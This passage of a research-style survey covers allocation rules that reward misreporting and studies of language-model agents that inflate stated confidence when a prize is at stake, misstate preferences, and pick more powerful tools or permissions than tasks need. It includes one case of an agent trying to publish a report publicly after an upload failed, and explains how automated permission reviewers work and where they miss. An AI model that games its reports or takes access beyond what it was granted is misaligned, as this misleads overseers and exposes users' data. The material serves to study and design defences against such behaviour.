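| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

A lower guarantee repays the third user more fully, but gives the others less to rely on from day to day.

But a user may gain by misreporting once past use affects future shares. Suppose a cluster has 16 processors, α is 0, and anyone who wants processors on a given day could use all 16. User A considers pretending to need nothing on the first day.

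| Day | Who wants processors | Shares if A is honest | Shares if A asks for nothing on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A 8, B 8 | B 16 |
| 2 | B and C | B 4, C 12 | C 16 |
| 3 | A and B | A 10, B 6 | A 16 |
| 4 | A and C | A 5, C 11 | A 8, C 8 |
| Total | | A 23, B 18, C 23 | A 24, B 16, C 24 |

A gives up 8 processors on the first day, which leaves B with the lowest priority. C therefore gets all the processors on the second day and uses up some of its priority. A gets all of them on the third day and splits them equally with C on the fourth, when it would have received the smaller share if it had reported honestly. A finishes with one more processor-day than it would have had with honest reports.

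This lie understates A's need, so an allocator that looks only for inflated requests would miss it. The lie is also risky because A has to predict everyone's demand for four days. If A turned out to need nothing after the first day, it would have given up 8 processors for no benefit. When α is 0, no user can gain in the current round by misreporting in that round. Whether this also holds for Karma with a higher guarantee is an open question.

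Zahedi and Freeman call a rule *credit fair* if, roughly, users who lend resources get priority when they want them back. They prove that no rule can be credit fair, efficient, anonymous and truthful over many rounds. Their own rule gives up truthfulness over many rounds but still guarantees that lying doesn't help in the current round.

An allocation rule can at least limit what users gain by lying. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) analyses a version of DRF that accounts for past allocations, and proves that misreporting can increase a user's benefit by a factor of at most 1 + ρ, where ρ measures how much the importance of a resource differs between users. If ρ is 0.2, no user can gain more than 20 percent.

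### When the allocator can measure use

An allocator relies less on a user's report when it can monitor what the user's programs do. Autopilot doesn't need an operator's guess about memory, and a scheduler that predicts runtimes from past jobs can ignore most of the padding in a new estimate.

Users' reports are still useful where past use is a poor guide. *TARE* (2026), a study of runtime prediction on supercomputers, finds that users' estimates are especially valuable for the jobs that use the most resources. A user about to run a simulation ten times larger than usual knows this before it appears in the usage records. Those records can also understate need, because they don't include what a program would have used beyond its limit.

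Measuring use also gives users a reason to manipulate their usage instead of their requests. Under Tsafrir and colleagues' scheme, a user could run two trivial jobs just before a long one, so that the scheduler would predict a short runtime and might start the long job early. The job would already be running by the time the scheduler corrected its prediction. A program could likewise raise its future memory limit by filling memory it doesn't need. This can do more harm than a false report, because an allocator can ignore the report, but nobody else can use the wasted capacity.

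Whether a user gains by wasting resources depends on how the allocator uses its measurements. The search company rewarded high use with dedicated machines, so running an empty loop helped a user get them. Ghodsi and colleagues note that DRF can work from measured consumption instead of reports, and then the same trick hurts the user. If user A adds an empty loop that occupies a second processor for every task, the scheduler measures each task as needing 2 processors and 4 GB. A would then get enough memory for 2.25 tasks instead of 3, and half of its processors would do no useful work.

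## Whether language-model agents inflate reports that decide their share

If an AI agent asks a cluster for eight processor hours and uses three, the scheduler's log records the difference but not the reason for it. Some of the excess may be a sensible safety margin. The agent may also have been trying to win a larger share, as a retailer does under the proportional rule, or have misjudged how long the job would take. The excess could also be a habit from training, since a model rewarded for finishing tasks and never penalized for processor hours has no reason to learn to ask for less.

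The right remedy for inflated reports depends on their cause. A truthful allocation rule, under which agents gain nothing by exaggerating, won't help an agent that can't estimate its own needs and may not stop one that exaggerates out of habit. Forecasting an agent's needs from its past jobs can correct its misjudgements but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

### Separating the causes by experiment

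To find out whether an agent is gaming, an experimenter can give it the same task and the same information several times and change only how its request affects its share. Suppose an agent gives these figures for a single job:

| Situation | Hours |
|---|---|
| Time the job takes on average | 3 |
| Agent's estimate when nothing depends on it | 4 |
| Request when there is enough for everyone | 6 |
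| Request when hours are scarce and shared in proportion to requests | 8 |

The agent overestimates the job by one hour. It adds two more even when there is enough for everyone, which could be a safety margin, a habit or both. The experimenter can work out a sensible margin from how much the job's length varies, as in the newsvendor problem, and treat the rest of those two hours as habit. Only the last two hours, which the agent adds only when there is a shortage, are shortage gaming.

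There seems to be no published experiment on whether language-model agents inflate their requests for computing time. The closest experiment, in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents overstate how sure they are when their stated confidence decides whose work gets used.

### A top-two selection based on stated confidence

In the experiment, six agents search the web for documents that answer a query. Each states the probability that its contribution is relevant, and a coordinating program uses only the two contributions with the highest stated probabilities. Two agents run on Qwen3-8B and two on Qwen3-4B, both small open models, and two run on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

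For each of 200 queries, Zhou and colleagues held the agents' documents, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same models for a final confidence figure under different stated payoffs. In the neutral condition they just asked again, as a control, because asking again moved the figure by 0.185 on average, up or down. In another condition they told the agents that selection carried a prize, and in a third they offered both the prize and a score for accuracy.

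| Payoff | Average change from neutral | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 0 | 0% |
| Prize for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Prize for selection and accuracy score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The eligible agents are those whose initial confidence was too low to put them in the top two. With a prize at stake, nearly all of them reported confidence above the old cutoff. Many must still have missed out, because the program had only two places. Retailers in the rationing game likewise gain nothing when they all inflate their orders equally.

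The evidence and the initial confidence were the same in every condition, so misjudgement can't explain the increase. A fixed habit of sounding confident can't explain it either, because that would have raised the neutral figures too. This is good evidence that these models inflate a report when given an incentive to.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what agents do when nobody describes the payoffs to them. A model has no obvious use for a prize in an experiment, and a prompt that describes prizes and cutoffs may lead it to play the part of a competitor. An agent that asks for processor hours might never consider how the scheduler divides them. Overstating confidence also differs from overstating need, because an agent that wins a place it didn't deserve has no surplus to store or pay for, so it lacks the main reason retailers have not to inflate their orders.

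### Why an accuracy score doesn't stop inflation

A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster in such a way that its average score is highest when it reports what it really believes. Zhou and colleagues use the Brier score, which for a reported probability r is

1 − (r − y)²

where y is 1 if the contribution turns out to be relevant and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent believes the probability is q and reports q + d, its expected score is

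1 − q(1 − q) − d²

The agent can't change the middle term, so it does best by setting d to zero. For example, an agent that believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.6 and 0.72 if it reports 0.8.

This works if the score is the agent's only payoff. But suppose selection also brings a prize b, and the platform multiplies the score by a weight η. An agent that has to exaggerate by d to reach the top two gains b and loses ηd², so exaggerating is profitable when

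b > ηd²

An agent wins the same prize whether it barely crosses the cutoff or clears it easily, but the penalty for misreporting shrinks quickly as the agent's true belief gets closer to the cutoff. An agent that believes 0.6 and needs 0.66 to win loses only 0.0036 by reporting 0.66. If the platform raises the penalty weight η to 100, that agent loses 0.36, but one that is only 0.01 short still loses just 0.01. No finite weight deters every agent, because some agent may always be close enough to the cutoff that the prize exceeds the penalty.

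The prize and the weight were both 1 in the experiment. Since d can't exceed 1, practically any agent that expected its rivals to be honest stood to gain by crossing the cutoff. It is therefore surprising that nearly half of the eligible agents did not cross it. Human retailers in Chen and colleagues' laboratory study also inflated their orders by less than the theory predicts.

The agents may have held back partly because they failed to work out the payoffs. In another version, Zhou and colleagues gave them a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report but left the choice to them. With the same prize and accuracy score, 75.3 percent crossed the cutoff. The prompt also contained the rivals' reports and a fixed set of permitted answers, so those changes may have contributed. Still, an allocator has reason to be wary of a rule that appears to work only because its agents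 calculate badly.

### Taking back the prize

Agents may misreport because they benefit from being selected. *Compensated proper scoring*, which Zhou and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Boutilier, removes this incentive by subtracting the value of being selected from the agent's payment. The agent then gains only from its accuracy score, so honest reporting is again its best strategy.

Their own proposal, the *audited pivot scoring mechanism*, adds two payments. A selected agent earns the value of its contribution if an audit finds the contribution relevant, and it pays for the loss it causes the others by taking a place, as in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction. Suppose there is one place, a rival reports 0.65, and an agent whose true estimate is 0.6 reports 0.66 to win. The agent earns 0.6 on average and pays 0.65 for displacing the rival, so it loses 0.05. The loss in its accuracy score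 brings the total loss to 0.0536, about 15 times the loss under compensated scoring.

The platform can audit a random sample of contributions. If it audits 30 percent of them, it divides the payments that depend on the audit by 0.3, which leaves the average payments unchanged. The audits must include contributions that the program didn't select and must not depend on what the agents reported.

With the payoff tool available, both mechanisms nearly eliminated inflation:

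| Mechanism | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Average distance from initial confidence | Same top two as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 75.3% | 0.325 | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 2.1% | 0.007 | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.8% | 0.014 | 85.5% |

The simpler mechanism reproduced the honest selection more often, but the pivot version tolerates mistakes better. When Zhou and colleagues had a program choose each agent's report using slightly wrong payoffs, it made errors that changed the selection 18.6 percent of the time under compensated scoring and 11.2 percent under pivot scoring.

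They also used such a program to measure how much inflated reports worsen results. In one test, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and the two diagnoses with the highest reported confidence were selected. When only an accuracy score restrained the reports, the selected diagnoses met the test's standard of success 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.7 percent under pivot scoring. These results show what agents would do if they calculated perfectly, not how language models behave unaided.

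Making the agents' beliefs more accurate did not remove the incentive to misreport. After the agents compared notes, the average error of their stated probabilities (measured by the Brier score) fell from 0.414 to 0.198. When the program then chose the most profitable reports under a prize and an accuracy score, those reports differed from the improved beliefs by 0.221 on average. The resulting selection matched the selection from honest reports for only 2.5 percent of queries.

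Both mechanisms depend on the platform knowing exactly what selection is worth to an agent. If the platform's estimate is off by 5 percent, pivot scoring makes the selection that honest reports would produce only 46.5 percent of the time, and compensated scoring does so about 15 percent of the time. This would be a serious obstacle for requests for processor hours, because the allocator doesn't yet know what extra hours are worth to an agent and is trying to find out. Infrequent audits also make payments erratic. With a 10 percent audit rate and six agents, about half of all rounds have no audit.

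### Rankings under rules that reward or punish lying

An experimenter can also keep the payoffs the same and change the rule. In school admissions, each applicant submits a ranking of schools, and a rule uses the rankings to assign places. Only some rules reward a false ranking. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings under five different rules.

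Each market had five applicants and five places. Hoshino and colleagues told the agents everyone's preferences and how the rule worked, but not which strategy was best. They used five sets of preferences and presented the market as a search for jobs, high schools or nurseries. They ran each combination 100 times with each model.

The *Boston mechanism* rewards applicants for lying about which school they prefer. Each school first fills its places from the applicants who ranked it first, and these places are final. Suppose an applicant prefers school X to school Y and ranks X first, but X rejects her. Y may already have given its last place to someone who ranked it first, even if Y would rather have had her. She would have done better to rank Y first. Under *deferred acceptance*, schools hold applicants only provisionally, so Y would drop the other person when she applied, and ranking X first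 would do her no harm.

| Rule | Honesty always best? | Share of truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order drawn at random | Yes | 99 to 100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | Close to 100% in most settings |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70 to 90% with Gemini, higher with GPT |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% on average where a lie could pay |
| Boston | No | By far the lowest |

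(In top trading cycles, applicants in effect swap the places for which they have priority. The efficiency-adjusted rule sets aside some priorities so that more applicants get a place they like.)

The models generally misreported their preferences when the rule rewarded it. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported usually got a place at least as good as the one they would have had if every agent had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting often backfired, even when the preferences made it possible to gain from it.

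The models were truthful more often than people under both rules. Unlike people, they were more truthful under deferred acceptance, which makes honesty optimal, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. In a comparable experiment, about 55 percent of human subjects were truthful under deferred acceptance and about 70 percent under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Given the same preferences, the models were truthful 95 percent of the time under the first rule and 87 percent under the second.

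Gemini lied more often under top trading cycles, where honesty is always the best strategy, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying can help. The theory alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how models will behave. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the complicated procedure or overthought it. An allocator that wants truthful requests from agents may do better with a simple rule such as a priority order.

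Incentives don't explain all of the differences. GPT was less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were identical. Some agents also named the rules and the best strategies under them, though the prompts had supplied neither. Much has been written about these rules, so the models may have recalled the right answer instead of working it out. They would have less to recall about a scheduler that a company wrote for its own cluster.

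### Bidding for a proportional share

The proportional rule itself appears in a study by Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, but with bids that cost money. Agents that run on Gemini Pro divide a fixed capacity in proportion to their bids, and each pays what it bid. If an agent bids x, its rival bids y and the whole capacity is worth 2 to the agent, its payoff is

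2x/(x + y) − x

With two such agents, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each gets half the capacity, a share worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. Having to pay for bids keeps them finite at equilibrium, whereas orders under the proportional rule can grow without limit when they cost nothing.

The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. When Yao and colleagues told them to maximize their payoff in the current round only, they converged on the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximize their total over many rounds, they changed their behaviour slowly and cautiously. In another prompt, the researchers explained that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would pay less. Two agents given this prompt lowered their bids and approached the best joint outcome. In one run, an agent that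 bid 0.1 against 0.2 reasoned that it was already earning 0.566, more than the 0.50 it had made in the first round, and kept its bid low.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a tendency to cooperate, but their prompt nearly instructs agents to do so. It sets a low-bid state as the goal, tells the agent to bid low to signal its intentions, and recommends matching a cooperative rival and punishing one that takes advantage. The cooperation was also fragile. When agents could see only the total of everyone's bids, they behaved erratically and did not reach the best joint outcome. In a related game in which firms choose how much to produce, cooperation weakened toward the end and disappeared in the last round.

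The bidding game is therefore better evidence about the effect of prompts than about unprompted greed. The same model competed or cooperated under the same allocation rule, depending on its operator's prompt. Agents may also be harder to restrain when requests are free, because an agent saves nothing by lowering its request.

### Over-ordering with nothing to gain

Language models also order too much when a larger share would not benefit them. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, four agents run the companies in a version of the beer game in which a typhoon may close an import port. They are told to minimize the cost of the whole supply chain, so no agent has a reason to take stock from another.

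An early warning gives a 50 percent chance that the port will close for three days, which would cut off about 12 units. A later update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent. The study ran each chain with and without the warnings on the same ten sequences of customer demand. Under a simple benchmark rule, the importer adds the expected loss, initially 6 units, to its target stock.

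| Who places the orders | Extra units ordered before an expected closure | Change in expected cost from the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rule | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |

(The extra units are totals for the whole chain when the update raises the risk. Without warnings or a closure, the models' chains cost between 618 and 1,051.)

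Three of the four models ordered far more than the benchmark. The warnings raised average costs for all four, although the increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. The agents could not cancel orders and received whatever they asked for, so they were hoarding, not inflating their orders. Since they shared one goal, the likely causes are misjudgement and habit, which the experiment can't separate.

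The agents may have erred by each insuring against the same risk without allowing for what the others would do. Most of the models stocked up even when acting as retailers and wholesalers, which the port doesn't supply directly, and this drew stock away from the importer just before it was needed. The benchmark rule does similar damage if all four companies follow it, and raised costs by 72.2 on the same ten demand sequences when they did.

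A single buyer can overreact too. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates drug shortages, with a language model buying medicines for a group of hospitals. The model's stockpiling rose from 7.7 percent to 16.9 percent when the regulator warned of possible shortages instead of waiting to confirm them. The buyer had no rivals, so it can't have been competing for a share. Some of the stockpiling was probably sensible, since the buyer's instructions made patient safety the top priority and storing drugs cost less than running out.

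Other results from the beer game are much more favourable to the models. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. The agents' costs were up to 80 percent lower than the students' in the best set-up, which used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with carefully chosen prompts, shared data and limits on orders.

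Some runs were very bad despite the low average. The same model facing the same demand could order sensibly in one run and wildly in the next, and the differences grew as orders passed up the chain. Long and colleagues found that asking the model several times and combining its answers did not solve the problem, which suggests that the cause was not just random variation in single answers. Capping each agent's budget helped, and further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain helped more.

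The effect of that training shows that training can change how much a model orders in a given situation, which is relevant to the third possible cause of excessive requests. Training that rewards the wrong thing could presumably make a model order too much, but none of these studies compares models trained with and without such a reward.

### How well agents predict what they will use

An agent can make an accurate request only if it can predict its own needs. The best evidence on this is about *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, work on 500 software problems four times each. They also asked the models to inspect the code and predict, before starting work, how many tokens they would need.

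The predictions correlated weakly with actual token use, at 0.39 at most, and tended to be too low for every model. Prediction is difficult partly because need varies between attempts at the same problem. The longest of a model's four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

Agents also underestimate this uncertainty. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared models' own predictions with those of a forecasting program trained on records of past tasks. GPT-5.4 gave ranges that should have contained its actual use 90 percent of the time, but they did so only 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for the program's ranges. An agent that sets its safety margin by its own estimate of the risk will therefore often ask for too little.

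Before a task starts, the program's single best guess is hardly better than the agent's. On software problems, GPT-5.4's own predictions were off by 152,000 tokens on average and the program's by 144,000. Once work was under way, the program predicted the remaining tokens much more accurately than the agent did, with an error of 80,000 compared with 126,000. An allocator could therefore grant a small budget at first and decide on the rest later, instead of relying on a single request at the start.

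Human reviewers can't easily tell which requests are reasonable. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7 percent of the problems experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. An auditor who judged requests by how hard the tasks looked would sometimes penalize an honest agent.

Usage records can also mislead. In the more expensive attempts, the agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, and beyond a moderate level of spending they were no more likely to succeed. An agent given too large a budget may therefore use all of it, making the original request look justified.

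Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use, so even an inflated request can be lower than what they use. Suppose an agent expects to use 600,000 tokens, asks for 900,000 because it knows that the allocator cuts requests, and ends up using a million. Comparing the request with actual use in the log would not reveal that the agent inflated its request by half. To detect this, the allocator would have to record the agent's estimate before the agent learns that tokens are scarce or that its answer will affect its share.

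## Requests for tools and permissions

Unlike tokens, a file isn't used up when an agent reads it. An operator can let a hundred agents read the same file without making it less useful to any of them. Without a shortage, agents don't compete for shares, so the proportional rule's incentive to exaggerate disappears.

A few permissions are scarce in the ordinary sense. A software licence may cover only ten users, and a database may let only one program change a record at a time. For most other permissions, the operator's tolerance for risk or the time available to review requests can run short instead.

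### Risk and attention as limited supplies

An operator can make access scarce by limiting the total risk it accepts. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed this for secret documents. Employees would spend tokens to get access, and one token would represent the risk of letting an average employee with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes how later researchers turned the idea into markets and personal budgets. If an operator divided a fixed stock of tokens among its agents according to their stated needs, the agents would have an incentive to overstate those needs, as in the rationing game.

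Operators don't have to make agents' requests compete. Of the three existing approaches for agents that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa compare, only one counts actions against a budget. Under the other two, each request is decided separately, so granting one agent's request doesn't reduce another's chances.

A reviewer's attention can run out even if nobody sets a budget for it. Many coding agents ask a person before they run a command, and users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably harmless. To find out how carefully people read them, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in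 a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

A shortage of attention differs from a shortage of memory chips because reviewers who get more requests than they can read carefully seem to approve a larger fraction, including some they should refuse. Unnecessary requests therefore harm the user rather than rival agents. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

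Better information helps reviewers use their attention more effectively. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55 percent of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24 percent with one that added information and organised it around consequences. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent.

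### Least privilege and the cost of excess access

Under the *principle of least privilege*, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a person or program should have only the access the job requires. *Over-privilege* is holding or using more access than that.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If the user connects it with an older type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can access.

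The extra access does no harm as long as the assistant does what the user wants. But if the assistant makes a mistake, or someone has planted instructions in the material it reads, the damage can spread to everything it can access. The harm falls on the user and anyone whose data the repositories contain, not on the assistant.

In the newsvendor model, the agent's penalty for having too few permissions, p, is positive because a missing permission can stop its task, but its penalty for having too many, h, is zero. An agent rewarded in training only for finishing tasks would therefore prefer to have every permission it might use. Excess access can also arise without a shortage or AI. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8 percent of which had more access than they needed.

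It can also be hard to say what an agent needs. A chip buyer needs some number of chips, but several different sets of permissions may be enough for one task. For example, an agent that has to find out when a meeting starts could read either the user's calendar or the email that contains the invitation, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft's Graph service, and 3 percent on Google's services, have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what an agent needs also depends on how it plans to do the task. The uniform rule doesn't carry over to permissions like these, because single-peaked preferences and a common cap both require amounts on a single scale.

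Sometimes a permission system gives an agent no way to state exactly what it needs. OAuth is a common standard for giving programs access to online accounts. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an ordinary OAuth permission can cover making transfers, but can't be limited to one transfer of $100 to Bob. An agent that has to make one payment must therefore ask for permission to make any payment. An auditor who compared the request with the payment would find that the agent had asked for much more access than it used, although it had misreported nothing.

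### How often agents choose too much access

Researchers have measured how often agents use more access than a task requires. In these benchmarks, the agent is allowed to use every available tool, and the researchers record which one it picks. The agent never reports its needs to whoever grants access, so the results can't show whether it would misreport them.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools that had limited powers and three that had broader ones, and any of the six could complete it. For example, an agent that had to record an employee's new manager could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. Two language models and human reviewers checked that the weaker tools were sufficient. These tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed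 connection. The agent had up to five turns per task.

Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of tasks. Rates ranged from about 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably make them use lower-privilege tools on legitimate tasks. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67 to 11 percent, but its over-privileged runs fell only from 69 to 63 percent. In a second model, over-privileged runs rose from 50 to 61 percent.

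*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models choose and use *skills*, which are written instructions for a type of task that also describe what the agent may do. In the first part, the model chose one skill from a list of 20 for each of 600 requests. In the second, it received a suitable skill for each of 1,543 requests and chose the tools to carry out the request. Each skill and tool had one of five levels of power, which the model could not see. The model failed if it chose a skill or tool that was too powerful, or if it gave no usable answer.

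Failure rates ran from 36 to 53 percent in the first part and from 45 to 67 percent in the second. They depended heavily on how the request was worded:

| Type of request | Failure rate across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Choosing a skill, required authority fairly clear | 3 to 17% |
| Choosing a skill, wording suggests too wide a scope | 75 to 87% |
| Choosing tools, smallest sufficient set obvious | 5 to 51% |
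| Choosing tools, broader tools need fewer details | 75 to 98% |

A model can ask for broader access than it needs without trying to win a larger share of anything. It may misjudge its need because it interprets a vague request too broadly. It may also pick a broad tool because that tool requires fewer details, much like the cluster users who asked for 24 hours to avoid estimating how long their jobs would run.

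The figures for tools probably overstate over-privilege. Li and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if it included any tool outside the smallest sufficient set. A model that added a harmless read-only tool was therefore counted the same as one that took administrator powers.

### Failed calls and unfilled orders

In Yang and colleagues' tests, much of the excess came after an error. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks. In 13 tasks it used one after trying a single weaker tool, and in 35 it did so after trying two.

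*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) compared the same tasks with and without errors. Qwen3-8B turned to a stronger tool too early in 57 percent of tasks when there were errors, and used a stronger tool in only 8 percent when there were none. In a similar case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

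This resembles hoarding after an unfilled order. Some players in the beer game raised both their orders and their target stock when deliveries became unreliable. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors make agents less confident in the weaker tools, much as late deliveries make a buyer less confident in a supplier.

But the beer-game player asks for more of the same goods to keep for later, while the agent picks a different, more powerful tool to use now. An agent that hoarded would try to keep access it no longer needed. The benchmark's closest equivalent is making a lasting change when a temporary one would do. The eleven models chose too much power in an average of 29 percent of tasks that offered this kind of excess, compared with 38 percent of tasks where the excess was an administrator's authority.

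Escalation also doesn't spread from agent to agent the way orders spread from store to store in an inventory run, because an agent that uses an administrator's tool doesn't change any other agent's access.

The setbacks also differ in how likely they are to recur. A store that sees an empty warehouse has good reason to expect more unfilled orders. In the benchmark, the tool failed on the first call but worked on the second, so an agent that expected further failures was wrong.

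### What agents request and how gatekeepers decide

An agent that must list the access it needs is closer to a requester in the supply-chain model. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic programming tasks and asked which files the agent would have to read, change or run for each. Leading models often left out access that the task required and included access that it didn't. Letting a model reason for longer made it err more consistently in the same direction, toward lists that were too broad or too narrow depending on the model.

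An agent inflating its requests would have no reason to leave out what it needed, so misjudgement is the more likely explanation. The experiment couldn't have detected gaming, because the models had no reason to expect anyone to cut their lists.

There seems to be no published study of whether agents exaggerate when they have to justify a request to a gatekeeper. Such a study could keep the task fixed and tell the agent either that the gatekeeper approves any reasonable list of tools and permissions or that it usually strikes out half the items. If the agent's lists are longer in the second case, it is inflating them. This could happen even when access isn't scarce, because a gatekeeper that routinely trims requests gives agents a reason to inflate them, just as a supplier that discounts every forecast gives buyers a reason to inflate theirs.

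Designers disagree about whether a system that approves or refuses an agent's requests should consider the agent's reasons at all. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a language model reads the agent's reasons for each request and judges whether the access is necessary and safe. It refuses anything unsafe, and allows anything clearly safe even if the need for it is unclear.

Claude Code's automated reviewer, by contrast, sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer also performed worse on cases of overeager behaviour when it could see the agent's messages and tool outputs.

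A rule that ignores reports can't reward false ones, but it also discards the useful information in true ones. Because the reviewer ignores an agent's reports, it can't tell whether the agent looked up which computing job belongs to the user or guessed. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the reviewer let 17 percent of the actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as giving more permission than it did.

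Few designers seem to have strategic agents in mind. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control what their agents may do. The designers who specified a threat from the agent considered that it might make mistakes or follow planted instructions, not that it might have aims of its own.

### Labels, training and expiring access

Perhaps the easiest remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on eight models with all 544 tasks. They added a note to each tool's description that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, but the agent was free to ignore the cost. They also tried telling the agent to use the least powerful tool that was sufficient and to retry at the same level after an error. As a control, they added irrelevant notes about response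 times.

The first call to each weaker tool always failed but later calls worked, so an agent could finish every task without a stronger tool. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models.

| What the agent saw | Used a stronger tool too early | Used one after trying all the weaker ones | Finished with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% |
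| Response times | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% |

(In the remaining runs, the agent did not finish the task.)

The labels halved the number of early choices of the stronger tool, but in most of the avoided cases the agent used it a few steps later. A label identifies the more powerful tool without giving the agent a reason to prefer the weaker one. The instruction gives a reason, but it also includes advice to retry, which is how to get past this benchmark's errors, so some of its benefit may come from that advice.

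Labels significantly reduced early choices for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made them in under 2 percent of tasks to begin with. In most tasks, Claude tried each weaker tool once, reported the errors and stopped, so it finished only a fifth of its tasks. It used little unnecessary access, but a user would have had to tell it to try again.

Training can change models' preference for stronger tools. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful tool use, then rewarded them for finishing with weaker tools and penalized them for turning to stronger ones too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged runs fell from 65 to 27 percent, while its scores on general tests changed little. This supports the idea that some of the excess is a habit from training, although the models practised on tasks built the same way as those in the tool-use test.

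Another remedy is to make access expire, which limits how long excess permissions can do harm. But an agent may not notice that its approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models in situations where an approval could change before the agent acted on it. Timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by three models and a smaller share by the other two. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. The service that carries out an action therefore has to verify the approval when it does so, rather than rely on the agent to check.

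Operators can also grant access step by step. Two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, prompt the user to approve a specific extension of their access when they need one, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This suits an agent whose needs become clear only as it works. But each extension requires another prompt, and the testers at Anthropic caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

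### Making powerful access more expensive

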